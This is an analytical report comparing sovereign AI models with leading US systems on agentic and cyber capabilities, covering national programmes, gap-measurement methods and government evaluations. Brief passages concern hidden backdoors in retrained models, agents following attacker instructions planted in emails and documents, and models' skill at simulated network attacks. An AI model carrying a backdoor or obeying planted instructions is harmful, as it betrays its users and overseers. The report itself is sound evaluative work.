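# Can sovereign AI models match the leading US systems in agentic and cyber capabilities?

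## What sovereign models are and which frontier they are compared with

A sovereign AI model is one built with a state's backing, or under its control, so that the country does not have to depend on foreign suppliers. Most are large language models. Developers first train these on enormous quantities of text to predict what comes next, then train them to answer questions, write software and carry out tasks. A few companies in the United States and China make nearly all of the strongest models. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) estimates that the US has 75 percent of the world's AI computing power and China has 15 percent, leaving 10 percent for all other countries.

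Here, a "sovereign model" means one from a country other than the United States or China. CSET counts both among the states that pursue sovereign AI, but the other states are the ones trying to catch up. Some of their governments fear losing access to a foreign product that hospitals, banks or armies rely on. Some want a domestic industry, or a model that handles their language and customs well. Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026) distinguishes a "harder" meaning of sovereignty, in which every component from chips to applications is domestic, from a "softer" one, in which a government accepts foreign dependencies but keeps some control over them. The harder version is out of reach for most countries, while the softer one is feasible but may give false comfort, since the foreign vendor keeps its leverage.

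### Degrees of sovereignty

Leaving aside chips and data centres, sovereign models differ mainly in where their weights come from. Weights, also called parameters, are the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and they hold what the model has learned. A country can train its own weights from scratch, train someone else's further, or run someone else's unchanged.

South Korea's science ministry requires models to be trained from scratch, with a domestic developer carrying out everything from model design to pre-training (the long first stage of learning from general data), according to Digital Today's *From scratch debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project*. A modified foreign model therefore does not qualify, however well it performs. Developers may borrow open-source parts, but Asia Business Daily reports that they must reset the weights and retrain on their own data.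 In January 2026, Naver Cloud, one of the country's best-known developers, lost its place in the state's competition under this rule, although it had passed the benchmark tests. Its model contained an encoder (the part that turns images into numbers a language model can use) with weights from Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's model family. Naver answered that the use was minimal and that it had its own encoder, and the ministry replied that the explanation had come too late.

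A.X K1, from a consortium led by SK Telecom, does meet the standard. It has 519 billion parameters and was trained for four months on 1,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing), according to Computer Weekly's *South Korea debuts foundation model in sovereign AI push*. Its independence does not extend to hardware, since the state's support for the Korean teams consists largely of American Nvidia chips.

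The cheaper route is to start from an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Several of the best are Chinese. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed account of this route, though from a company, Thomson Reuters, rather than a state. The company took a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters and trained it further for professional work in law, tax and journalism, using at most 368 Nvidia B200 chips at a time. Computing for the final training run cost under $450,000. The whole effort cost about $40 million, most of it for research and engineering that the company expects to reuse.

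The resulting model averaged 78.5 on their tests, up from 73.0 for the original Qwen and about 99 percent of the 79.5 scored by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, the best in the comparison. The tests lean towards legal work, though, and on the only coding measure the model scored 39.9, against 57.4 for Opus and 43.9 for the original Qwen. Further training had made the model slightly worse at programming while improving it elsewhere, including on general agent tasks, where it beat Opus by 89.1 to 83.4.

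Chen and colleagues changed much of the model's conduct through retraining, raising its political neutrality score from 51.5 to 97.3, but they had no say over the data in Alibaba's original training and still needed foreign chips. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), which argues for models that are open from end to end, warns that a retrained model may pass every test and still carry a hidden backdoor, because the tests cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to check. This risk may be tolerable in a chatbot but is serious in a model that defends a power grid, and it is the best argument for the Korean rule. Kyung-jeon Lee, a Kyung Hee University professor quoted in Digital Today, argues instead that what counts is the right to modify and operate a model independently, and that a country with this right need not start from zero.

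The most limited form of sovereignty is hosting a foreign model on domestic machines. CSET describes how the Chinese firm Zhipu AI markets "sovereign LLM infrastructure" to foreign governments, with Malaysia, Saudi Arabia and Kenya among the countries that can host such systems. The data stay in the country, and if the country holds the weights, nobody abroad can easily switch the model off. A country that only rents access over the internet has no such protection, as a June 2026 US order against access to two Anthropic models showed. But even a country that hosts the model still depends on the foreign developer for the next version.

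*Sovereign AI* (2025) treats sovereignty as a matter of degree and defines an index of it as a weighted sum over four pillars, including computing infrastructure and control over models. The weights are policy choices, so no score is neutral, and two governments with identical dependencies can reach different ones. How a model was built also affects what its performance shows. A model built on Alibaba's Qwen inherits most of its ability from Qwen, so its benchmark scores are weak evidence of what the country could build alone.

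### The main national programmes

At the end of 2026 the programmes look like this:

- South Korea has narrowed a competition among domestic developers to three teams, with two finalists due in February 2027, and plans to start a separate 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) frontier project in March, as Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, reports.
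- France supports home-grown firms, above all the Paris developer Mistral AI, while it continues to use foreign chips, by CSET's account.
- The European Commission has proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act that would sort public-sector cloud and AI services into four security tiers, the strictest of which would in effect shut out American-owned providers, according to Barczentewicz, in *EU's AI Sovereignty Between Mythos and GLM 5.2*.
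- The United Kingdom has set up a Sovereign AI Unit with £500 million in backing, Stanford HAI notes.
- Canada launched a C$2 billion strategy for domestic AI computing in December 2024 and has put public money behind Cohere, a Toronto developer.
- India funds computing, datasets and start-ups through its IndiaAI Mission, and CSET also lists a government-backed model effort, BharatGen.
- Japan's economy ministry has subsidised computing for domestic model developers since 2024 through a programme named GENIAC.
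- The United Arab Emirates takes a state-led approach, and a government research institute in Abu Dhabi develops the Falcon models.
- Switzerland has Apertus, a fully open multilingual model that two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre trained with over 10 million GPU-hours on a public machine, according to the analyst firm theCUBE Research.

Sovereign AI efforts have different aims. Stanford HAI mentions that Chile and Taiwan are investing in their own models for cultural autonomy, and a model can serve that purpose well even if it is useless for finding software flaws. South Korea is the clearest case for a comparison with the frontier because its government set a numerical goal of 95 percent of the performance of leading models.

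### The layers of the frontier

The frontier is the set of most capable models at a given date, which in practice come from a few US laboratories. It has layers that differ in who can use them.

Some frontier models are on general sale, and in early December 2026 the leading ones are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. Anyone with an account can use or test them. Restricted models are finished but go only to selected organisations. The standard example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to about 50 organisations because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fox, in *5 Takes on Mythos*, knew of no company or government in Europe among them. The laboratories also have models that they use or test internally and have offered to nobody. Outsiders learn of these, if at all, from the companies.

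A government can usually measure a national target only against models on general sale, because measurement requires access. To find out whether its model has reached some share of the leading model's score, it has to run both on the same test or rely on a testing firm that has done so. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, was able to test Mythos Preview, but a country cannot base a target on a model that its own evaluators may never be able to test, or on one the developer has not announced. "Near parity" in official use therefore means close to the best model on the market, and the gap to the best model in existence is larger by an unknown amount.

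Even the public layer can be tested only imperfectly. Chen and colleagues ran every model the same way, but they could reach the closed ones only through the provider's own service, and they could not rule out that the provider had added instructions or routed requests without their knowledge. They gave up on a fair test of how well the closed models resist attack, because unknown guardrails probably interfered. Guardrails matter most in cybersecurity. Barczentewicz describes those on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable as aggressive. When a guardrail blocks a request, a test of the public product records the refusal, not the underlying model's ability, so a sovereign model without guardrails could look closer to the frontier than it is.

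Estimates of how far behind a model is also depend on which layer it is compared with. Barczentewicz, who tried the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.2 on coding work, guessed it was four to five months behind Claude Opus 4.8 but five to six behind Mythos and Fable. Fox thought open-weight models would realistically need one to two years to match Mythos in cyber capability, while Barczentewicz thought they might do so before the end of 2026. Both forecasts are informed opinions rather than measurements, and the question was unsettled even among people who follow it closely.

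The frontier also moves, so a model that reaches its target level a year late will still trail the leading systems. In Lee's article, Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University said of South Korea's plans that "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different."

### Agentic and cyber capability

Agentic capability is the ability to use tools to complete a task of many steps with little human help. If an online shop charges some customers tax twice, a chatbot can suggest what might be wrong, while an agent can open the shop's code, find the faulty calculation, change it, run the tests and, if the change has broken something else, try again until they pass. Keeping to the goal and noticing mistakes is harder than any single step, because an early error can spoil everything after it.

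Cyber capability is the ability to find, exploit or repair weaknesses in software and networks. In a test that Fox describes, the AI Security Institute asked models to carry out a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. The example suggests that agentic and cyber capabilities overlap, because an attack on a network is a long agentic task in which defenders have tried to block every step. A model that is weak at one is unlikely to be strong at the other.

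A language model only produces text. To act, it needs a harness, the software around it that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. If the model writes a command to run tests, the harness runs them and returns the result. The same model can do much better in a good harness than in a poor one, so a comparison is fair only if both models have harnesses of similar quality. Chen and colleagues therefore ran all models in one harness and gave them identical tools wherever a test called for tools.

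A fair comparison also holds constant the token budget, which is the most tokens a model may use on one task, including its intermediate reasoning. Tokens are the words or fragments of words that models read and write. By Computer Weekly's figures, the 128,000 tokens that A.X K1 can take in at once come to about 100,000 words of Korean. A larger budget allows more attempts and more checking, but costs more money. SK Telecom says A.X K1 needs on average 4.6 times fewer tokens than competitors of similar performance. If that held on agentic work, A.X K1 would get further than those competitors on the same budget. But the comparison Computer Weekly reports concerns heavy computation such as mathematical reasoning, so whether the advantage extends to agentic work is an open question.

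### Why Chinese models serve as a comparison

There are few public tests of sovereign models on long agentic tasks, and even fewer on cyber tasks. Chinese open-weight models provide some of the missing evidence, because they are the strongest models from outside the United States and independent testers can freely download and examine them. Barczentewicz calls Chinese developers the only serious followers of the US laboratories. South Korean official figures support this view. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the science ministry named the Korean model Motif 3 the best from any country other than the United States and China, and that it ranked tenth in the world on a widely used index. All nine models above it were therefore American or Chinese.

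Chinese developers also have far more resources than most national programmes. On CSET's figures, China has more computing power than all other countries except the United States combined. 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진*, quotes South Korea's second vice science minister, Ryu Je-myung, as saying that support on the scale of 1,000 GPUs per company is hardly enough to keep up with frontier models. Ryu called it unrealistic to aim to compete equally with the richest US companies, but thought that much larger public and private investment could bring a Korean model close to China's best. The Chinese models are thus a goal for at least one national programme as well as a stand-in for it. They also compete with it, since many Korean workplaces already use them, as the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, acknowledged in 서 (2026), *배경훈 부총리 "독파모 계속된다…프론티어 AI에도 도전*.

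If well-funded Chinese laboratories trail the frontier by a certain distance on some skill, a smaller sovereign programme that trains from scratch will probably trail by at least as much. However, a Chinese model's success at a task does not show that a sovereign model can do it too. The inference about the gap is also weaker for a country that builds on Chinese weights, since it starts with a finished Chinese model and may surpass it on chosen tasks, as Thomson Reuters did in legal work. Chinese scores may also overstate ability. Barczentewicz reports a common suspicion that developers prepare their models for well-known benchmarks, so that the models do worse on real work such as searching for software vulnerabilities.

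How large is the gap between sovereign models and the best US systems that a government can buy? Is it wider in long autonomous tasks and cybersecurity than in the question-and-answer tests behind most headline scores? Can a country with a fraction of the computing power and money come close to matching the US systems, and stay close as the frontier advances?

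## How a capability gap is measured

There are three common ways to state the gap between two models. A score ratio is one model's score divided by the leading model's score on the same test. South Korea's 95 percent target is a score ratio. A lag is the number of months after the frontier reached some level that another model reached it. An ability scale estimates each model's position on a single line from the tasks it solved, and the gap is the distance between two models' positions.

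These measures can give very different results even for a single pair of models. In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, alongside OpenAI's GPT-5.5. DeepSeek V4 Pro's score was 97 percent of GPT-5.5's on one mathematics test and 45 percent on a hacking test. It was about eight months behind overall, and 460 points behind on CAISI's ability scale. DeepSeek V4 Pro is included for comparison and is not a sovereign model, but gaps for sovereign models are calculated the same way.

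### Score ratios

The mathematics test consists of 30 competition problems. GPT-5.5 solved all of them and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 97 percent, a difference of about one problem. The test is saturated, meaning that the best models solve nearly every problem. A government whose model scored 97 percent could truthfully claim more than 95 percent of the leader's performance. The hacking test has 285 difficult challenges in which the solver must break into a deliberately flawed program. GPT-5.5 solved 71 percent, and CAISI estimated from a subset of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve 32 percent.

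Saturation also hides change over time. Once the leader scores 100, it cannot go higher, so the ratio of the follower's score to the leader's can only rise or stay the same, even if the leader's advantage on harder work is growing.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, describe a test score mathematically as an average of a model's success rates at different levels of difficulty, weighted by how many questions the test has at each level. If two models do equally well on easy questions but differ on hard ones, a mostly easy test will show them nearly tied. The researchers estimated the difficulty of every question in 25 well-known benchmarks and compared each benchmark with an even spread from easiest to hardest. In ten of them, matching the even spread would require moving the questions by an average of at least a tenth of the whole difficulty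 range. An even spread is only a neutral default, and a ministry that cares about long agentic work should want more weight at the hard end. The researchers also proved that if a test has no questions within some band of difficulty, it can miss an improvement confined to that band, however many times the test is repeated. It follows that the test can also miss a gap between two models that is confined to that band.

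### The ability scale

CAISI tries to separate the ability of the models from the difficulty of the tasks. It uses a one-parameter item response model, a method from the design of school and university examinations:

p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the probability that a given AI model solves a given task, θ (theta) is the model's ability and δ (delta) is the task's difficulty. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. When ability equals difficulty, p is one half. CAISI cannot observe θ or δ directly, so it estimates them by finding the values that best fit a large table of models' results on each task.

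Under this formula, a model's odds of success, meaning its chance of success divided by its chance of failure, are e^(θ − δ). If two models attempt the same task, δ cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their abilities. A given gap in ability therefore multiplies the odds by the same factor on an easy task as on a hard one.

CAISI reports ability in points, and a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 had 1260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro had 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times as high. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves 80 percent of the time, its odds are 4 to 1. Dividing by 14 gives DeepSeek V4 Pro odds of about 0.28 to 1, or a success rate of 22 percent. Each ability estimate has a margin of error of 28 points either way, so if the two errors are independent, the factor of 14 could plausibly be anywhere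 from 11 to 18.

The same 460-point gap produces very different score ratios as the tasks get harder, and a 95 percent ratio can correspond to very different gaps. The last column below converts these gaps into time. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier, so the frontier had gained roughly 460 points in eight months, or about 58 a month.

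| Leader's success rate | Success rate 460 points lower | Score ratio | Distance allowed by a 95 percent ratio | Time the frontier took to gain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 88% | 88% | 319 points | 5.5 months |
| 80% | 22% | 28% | 41 points | 3 weeks |
| 50% | 7% | 13% | 17 points | 9 days |

So a target of "95 percent of the leader" may allow a delay of more than five months or of little more than a week, depending on the tasks. Applying the percentage to the ability scale would not solve this problem, because that scale has no natural zero and only differences between scores are meaningful. Adding 1,000 points to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predicted success rates unchanged, but a model with 800 points to the leader's 1,260 would go from 63 percent of the leader's score to 80 percent.

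The formula's figures of 80 and 22 percent apply to a single task or a set of equally hard ones. Scores were closer on two actual tests, which mix easy and hard tasks. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model must rewrite a program in another programming language, the scores were 78 and 44 percent. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, they were 79 and 46 percent. Mixing alone could produce gaps of about this size. Suppose that GPT-5.5 solves half the tasks on a test 99 percent of the time and the other half 60 percent of the time. Its average is then about 80 percent, and a model 460 points lower averages 49 percent. Anyone who calculates the difference in ability from two test averages, as if they came from a single task, will therefore usually underestimate it.

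A more serious weakness is the assumption that ability is a single quantity, which implies that a model with a higher score should do better on every test. Claude Opus 4.6 had 999 points, 199 more than DeepSeek V4 Pro, but DeepSeek's model did slightly better on all three mathematics tests and on one of the two science tests. Opus was well ahead in hacking and on PortBench. The overall score therefore depends on how much each field counts. CAISI gave its five fields equal weight, but a country with no interest in olympiad mathematics might reasonably choose different weights.

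The estimates also need enough data. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated test results under 18,000 conditions and found that methods that can handle large benchmarks could give unreliable rankings when there were few models or their abilities were unevenly distributed. CAISI's scale rests on 35 models, far fewer than the number of students in a typical examination study. When models have taken different tests, simple averages favor those that faced mostly easy tasks, and *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) shows in simulations that this can produce misleading rankings. An item response model can correct for the difficulty of the tasks each model faced, so despite its faults it is the better tool for following a gap across many tests.

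### Lag in months

Testers measure a lag by finding the earlier frontier model that did about as well as the new one and counting the months between their release dates. A lag, like a ratio, varies with the type of task. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on short hacking tasks. On long simulated attacks, it matched Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier.

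A gap measured in months is easy to understand, but it doesn't measure how much the frontier improved in that time, which depends on the rate of progress. Testers often describe ability by the length of task a model can complete at a chosen success rate, where length means the time a human expert would need. If this length doubles every D months, a model that lags by L months can complete tasks 2^(−L/D) times as long as those the leader can complete.

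AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives a doubling time of 4.7 months for the length of hacking tasks that AI models can complete. At that rate, a country whose models are six months behind could complete tasks 2^(−6/4.7), or about 41 percent, as long as the leader's. To reach 95 percent, it could be no more than about 11 days behind. With the eight-month doubling time that AISI had estimated in November 2025, a six-month lag would leave the country at 59 percent, and it could be up to 18 days behind and still reach 95 percent. Even then, a programme that needs months to train a model could not stay that close unless it was itself at the frontier.

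The lag can therefore shrink while the capability gap grows. In *On Kimi K3*, the newsletter writer thezvi guessed that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was about six months behind, less than before, but added that "the months are denser now." For example, if the leader's task length doubles every eight months, a follower eight months behind has half the leader's task length. If the doubling time falls to 4.7 months and the lag falls to six, the follower has only 41 percent.

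### Long tasks

Small differences in reliability matter most when a task has many steps. Suppose a task has 32 steps, like the simulated network attack described earlier, and a single failed step fails the whole task. A leading model that succeeds at each step with probability 0.99 completes the task 0.99^32, or 72 percent, of the time. A rival with 95 percent of that per-step reliability succeeds at each step with probability 0.9405 and completes the task 14 percent of the time, which is 19 percent of the leader's score. To reach 95 percent of the leader's score on whole tasks, the rival would need to succeed at 98.84 percent of steps, compared with the leader's 99 percent.

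*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates how long a task a model can manage. If p is here the chance of success at each step and s is the success rate required for the whole task, the longest feasible task has about ln(s)/ln(p) steps. With s at one half, the leader in the example can manage 69 steps and the rival 11. The formula is also encouraging for the rival, because when p is close to 1, a small increase in p greatly increases the number of steps a model can manage.

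This assumes that the chance of success is the same at every step, whatever happened before, and that an agent cannot repair a mistake. Both assumptions are false to some degree, and the resulting errors are not all in the same direction.

Sinha and colleagues tested the first with a task simple enough that failures could not come from poor planning or missing knowledge. At each turn, the model had to look up a word's number in a list and add it to a running total. Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. It fell further when the researchers planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns, so earlier mistakes made later ones more likely. Larger models showed the same effect, but models that reason at length before answering were largely free of it. Since the leading models now all reason this way, this objection is much weaker.

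Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave a small open model chains of simple calculations in a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps. The model got those first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second model, from another developer, showed a larger drop between 48-step and 96-step chains. A step can therefore be harder simply because it belongs to a longer task, in which case success rates from short tests will overstate performance on long ones. However, these were arithmetic exercises, and the same effect has not yet been shown in agents that use tools.

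Researchers also disagree about what happens within real agentic tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, examined results from METR, an American research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can do. He found that the results fitted well with a constant risk of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task. Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, which lets us convert a lag into a score ratio. If a six-month lag means that a model can do tasks only 41 percent as long as the leader can at the same success rate, it should have about 73 percent of the leader's score on tasks that the leader completes 80 percent of the time, and about 37 percent on tasks that the leader completes half the time.

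In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate after a new analysis by Gus Hamilton found that the risk of failure falls as a task proceeds. Zhao replies that the data cannot show this. Some tasks are easier per minute than others, and the long tasks that agents complete are disproportionately the easy ones. A mixture of tasks, each with a constant or even a rising risk, can therefore produce the same overall curve as a falling risk. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the original paper. Zhao seems right that success rates by task length will not settle whether the risk falls. It would help to record whether repeated runs are still on course at fixed points in the task.

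The dispute matters most for work that must be reliable. Ord notes that two curves that fit METR's results about equally well differ by a factor of 20 in their estimates of how long a task a model can complete 99 percent of the time. Similar task lengths for two models at a 50 percent success rate are therefore weak evidence of similar task lengths at 99 percent.

The second assumption, that mistakes are final, makes the simple formula too pessimistic. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) classifies a run as clean, contaminated by an error, or failed beyond repair. In its illustration, an agent makes an error in 3 percent of clean steps, and an unrepaired error has a 5 percent chance of ending the run at each later step. About 10 percent of runs survive 100 steps if the agent never repairs errors, compared with about 60 percent if it has a 25 percent chance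 of repairing an error at each step. Two models that make errors equally often could therefore have a sixfold difference in survival rate on long tasks, and a test of single steps would not show it.

Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together. In 72 percent of them, the record contained evidence that contradicted the mistake before the run failed, and in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on it. The study shows how agents fail to recover from mistakes, but not how often, because it included only failed runs. Another limitation is that an AI model annotated the runs.

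The 32-step attack allows a rough check of the formula on real agents. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, reached step 17 on average, while the most capable US models reached step 28.5. If each run stops at its first unrepaired failure, these averages correspond to constant success rates per step of about 95.8 percent for Kimi K3 and 99.3 percent for the US models. By this estimate, Kimi K3 was about 96 percent as reliable per step as the US models. The same rates imply that Kimi K3 would complete about 25 percent of its runs and the US models about 80 percent. Kimi K3 actually completed one run in ten, and the US models six or seven in ten.

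Both figures are below the prediction. This would be expected if a few late steps are much harder than the rest, but ten attempts are too few to rule out chance. AISI saw a similar pattern in GLM-5.2, which kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. The formula is wrong in detail, but the comparison supports its main implication, since a difference of a few percent per step accompanied a roughly sixfold difference in finished attacks.

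### Sources of error

Any of these measures can be wrong if the underlying test scores are wrong. One cause is contamination, which occurs when a model's training data included a test's tasks or answers, so that its score partly reflects memory. Evaluators can guard against this by using held-out tests, whose tasks are unpublished. DeepSeek V4 Pro appeared to be about two months behind the frontier on the tests its developer reported, but eight months behind on CAISI's tests, some of which were unpublished. Its score was 91 percent of GPT-5.5's on a public test of repairing software and 56 percent on the unpublished PortBench. Contamination may explain these differences, but PortBench may also separate strong models better, and developers can choose which results to report, whereas CAISI fixed its list of tests in advance. Public tests may also have leaked into the training data of American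 models, in which case both models' scores are too high and the ratio between them may be about right.

Elicitation means getting a model to perform at its best by finding suitable instructions, settings and a good harness. Weak elicitation makes a model look less able than it is. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without a three-line prompt recommended by its developer. On the 30-problem competition test, it scored 98.6 with the prompt, against 100 for GPT-5.5. Without the prompt, it would have reached at best 94 percent of GPT-5.5's score, so the prompt could decide whether a model meets a 95 percent target. AISI acknowledges that it made no special effort to optimise the open-weight models it tested and probably underestimates them slightly. Developers' own results tend to be too high. Moonshot AI's figures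 for Kimi K3 come from runs at maximum effort, typically with many more tokens than its rivals use in similar tests, according to thezvi.

A tight limit on tokens tends to make the gap between strong and weak models look smaller. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens for each short hacking task so that it can compare models over time. It says that this limit understates what frontier models can do, and that recent models gain disproportionately from larger budgets in its simulated attacks. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that the length of task OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could complete half the time rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when testers repeated its failed attempts with a larger budget of 10 million tokens. Part of that gain may be luck, because only the failed attempts were repeated.

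In its July tests of ability, CAISI ran the leading US models with their system-level guardrails switched off, so that refusals would not lower the scores. The public versions keep these guardrails. For a hospital or ministry that can buy only the public version, the practical gap on blocked tasks is therefore smaller than such tests show, and a less capable model without guardrails may even be more useful.

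Finally, the scales themselves change. CAISI fitted its overall scale to 16 benchmarks in May 2026 and to 15 in July, and it fits a separate scale for cyber capability. Each fit estimates all the abilities and difficulties from scratch, so 800 points on one scale may not equal 800 on another, and only distances within a single fit are safe to compare. Composite indices have the same problem, including the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a combined benchmark score that South Korea uses in its official evaluation. If the publisher replaces easy tests with hard ones, a follower's ratio can drop sharply although neither model has changed. On CAISI's formula, a model 460 points behind would go from 88 percent of the leader's score to 28 percent if harder tasks cut the leader's score from 99 percent to 80 percent. A percentage target is therefore well defined only if it specifies the index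 version, the leading model and the date.

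## Independent tests of reasoning and software agents

Two government reports from 2026 identify their models, tests and dates precisely enough to show how the gap varies by type of work. CAISI published the first, on DeepSeek V4 Pro, in May. The second, published in July, covers GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI. Neither model is sovereign in the sense used here, but both serve as comparisons.

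CAISI downloaded both sets of weights and ran them on cloud machines it controlled, using the developers' recommended settings. It first reproduced the developers' own scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to rule out a faulty installation.

On the agentic tests, every model worked in the same simple harness, a loop in which the model reasons, uses a tool, reads the result and starts again. Every model also had the same budget of 500,000 weighted tokens on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, and 1 million on PortBench. CAISI's weighted count adds together all the tokens the model writes, 23 percent of the new tokens it reads, and 2 percent of all the tokens it reads, including those it rereads at each turn. An agent that writes 400,000 tokens and reads 20 million, of which 200,000 are new, has used 846,000 weighted tokens.

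One of the two software tests, SWE-bench Verified, consists of 489 real problems from 12 popular open-source projects, and anyone can look them up. The other, PortBench, is unpublished and requires a model to rewrite a command-line tool in another programming language. CAISI scores PortBench by the share of hidden test cases that the rewritten tool passes, so a model could score 40 without finishing any program.

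The scores below come from the July report, except those for ARC-AGI-2, which CAISI used in May but not in July. The last column shows the better Chinese score divided by the best US score.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97.1 | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 99% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96.4 | 95.5 | 97.3 | 96.4 | 97.7 | 99% |
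| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 95.7 | 97.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 | 99% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 90.4 | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 | 96% |
| FrontierScience (science) | 73.5 | 74.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 | 90% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 73.6 | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 | 84% |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private (puzzles) | 46 | – | – | 79 | – | 58% |
| PortBench (software, unpublished) | 43.8 | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 | 55% |

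Mythos Preview is a restricted model, but leaving it out barely changes the bottom row, because GPT-5.5, which was generally available, did almost as well on PortBench.

The near-parity in mathematics is narrower than it looks. All three tests are nearly saturated sets of school competition problems. FrontierMath, a much harder benchmark, gives a different picture. Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro there, a model seven months older, according to the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

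Task difficulty and unfamiliarity could explain the pattern of gaps in the table about as well as the difference between answering questions and acting as an agent. The two widest gaps are on the two tests with held-out tasks, and one of these, ARC-AGI-2, has nothing to do with software.

Odds allow a fairer comparison between rows than score ratios do. Mythos Preview's odds of success were 1.2 times GLM-5.2's on GPQA Diamond, 1.7 times on FrontierScience, 2.8 times on SWE-bench Verified and 5.6 times on PortBench. These figures are rough because PortBench gives partial credit. Mythos Preview's lead seems to widen steadily towards agentic work, but GPT-5.5's does not. Its odds were 2.0, 1.3, 1.4 and 5.0 times GLM-5.2's on the same four tests, so its lead on SWE-bench Verified, the public software test, was no greater than in science.

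An earlier evaluation also found that the gap depends on which American developer is the comparison. In late 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on GPQA and competition mathematics but lost on SWE-bench Verified, by 56.2 to 66.7. It trailed OpenAI's GPT-5 by about 7 points on SWE-bench Verified and 8 on OTIS-AIME, but was slightly ahead on SMT. The wider gap on the public software test than on reasoning tests therefore seems to appear mostly in comparisons with Anthropic's models. The evidence for a wide gap with both companies in software work comes from a single test, PortBench.

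Still, PortBench seems to measure something that does not automatically improve with general progress. GLM-5.2 came out about two months after DeepSeek V4 Pro and did no better. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 scored about the same as Opus 4.6, which was almost four months older. Mythos Preview, launched seven weeks before Opus 4.8, scored almost 20 points higher.

The software gap has also lasted. On SWE-bench Verified, the best Chinese score in CAISI's tests rose from 56 in the 2025 evaluation to 75 in July 2026, but the best US score rose from 67 to 90, so the Chinese score stayed at 84 percent of the US score. In math, the best Chinese score on OTIS-AIME rose from 92 to 99 percent of the best US score over the same period, and the two countries were already about level on SMT in 2025.

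Chinese agents do appear to have become less vulnerable to instructions that attackers plant in the emails and documents the agents handle. In September 2025, CAISI found that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as US agents to follow such instructions. In 2026, none of the publicly known attacks that CAISI tried on GLM-5.2 succeeded. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks on each model, GLM-5.2 appeared to resist longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as the US models.

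### Developers' claims

DeepSeek's own tests had implied a lag of two months, while CAISI estimated eight. Z.ai claimed a smaller lag, placing GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, at similar token use, when Opus 4.7 was two months old and Opus 4.8 was less than three weeks old. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months old, and significantly below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

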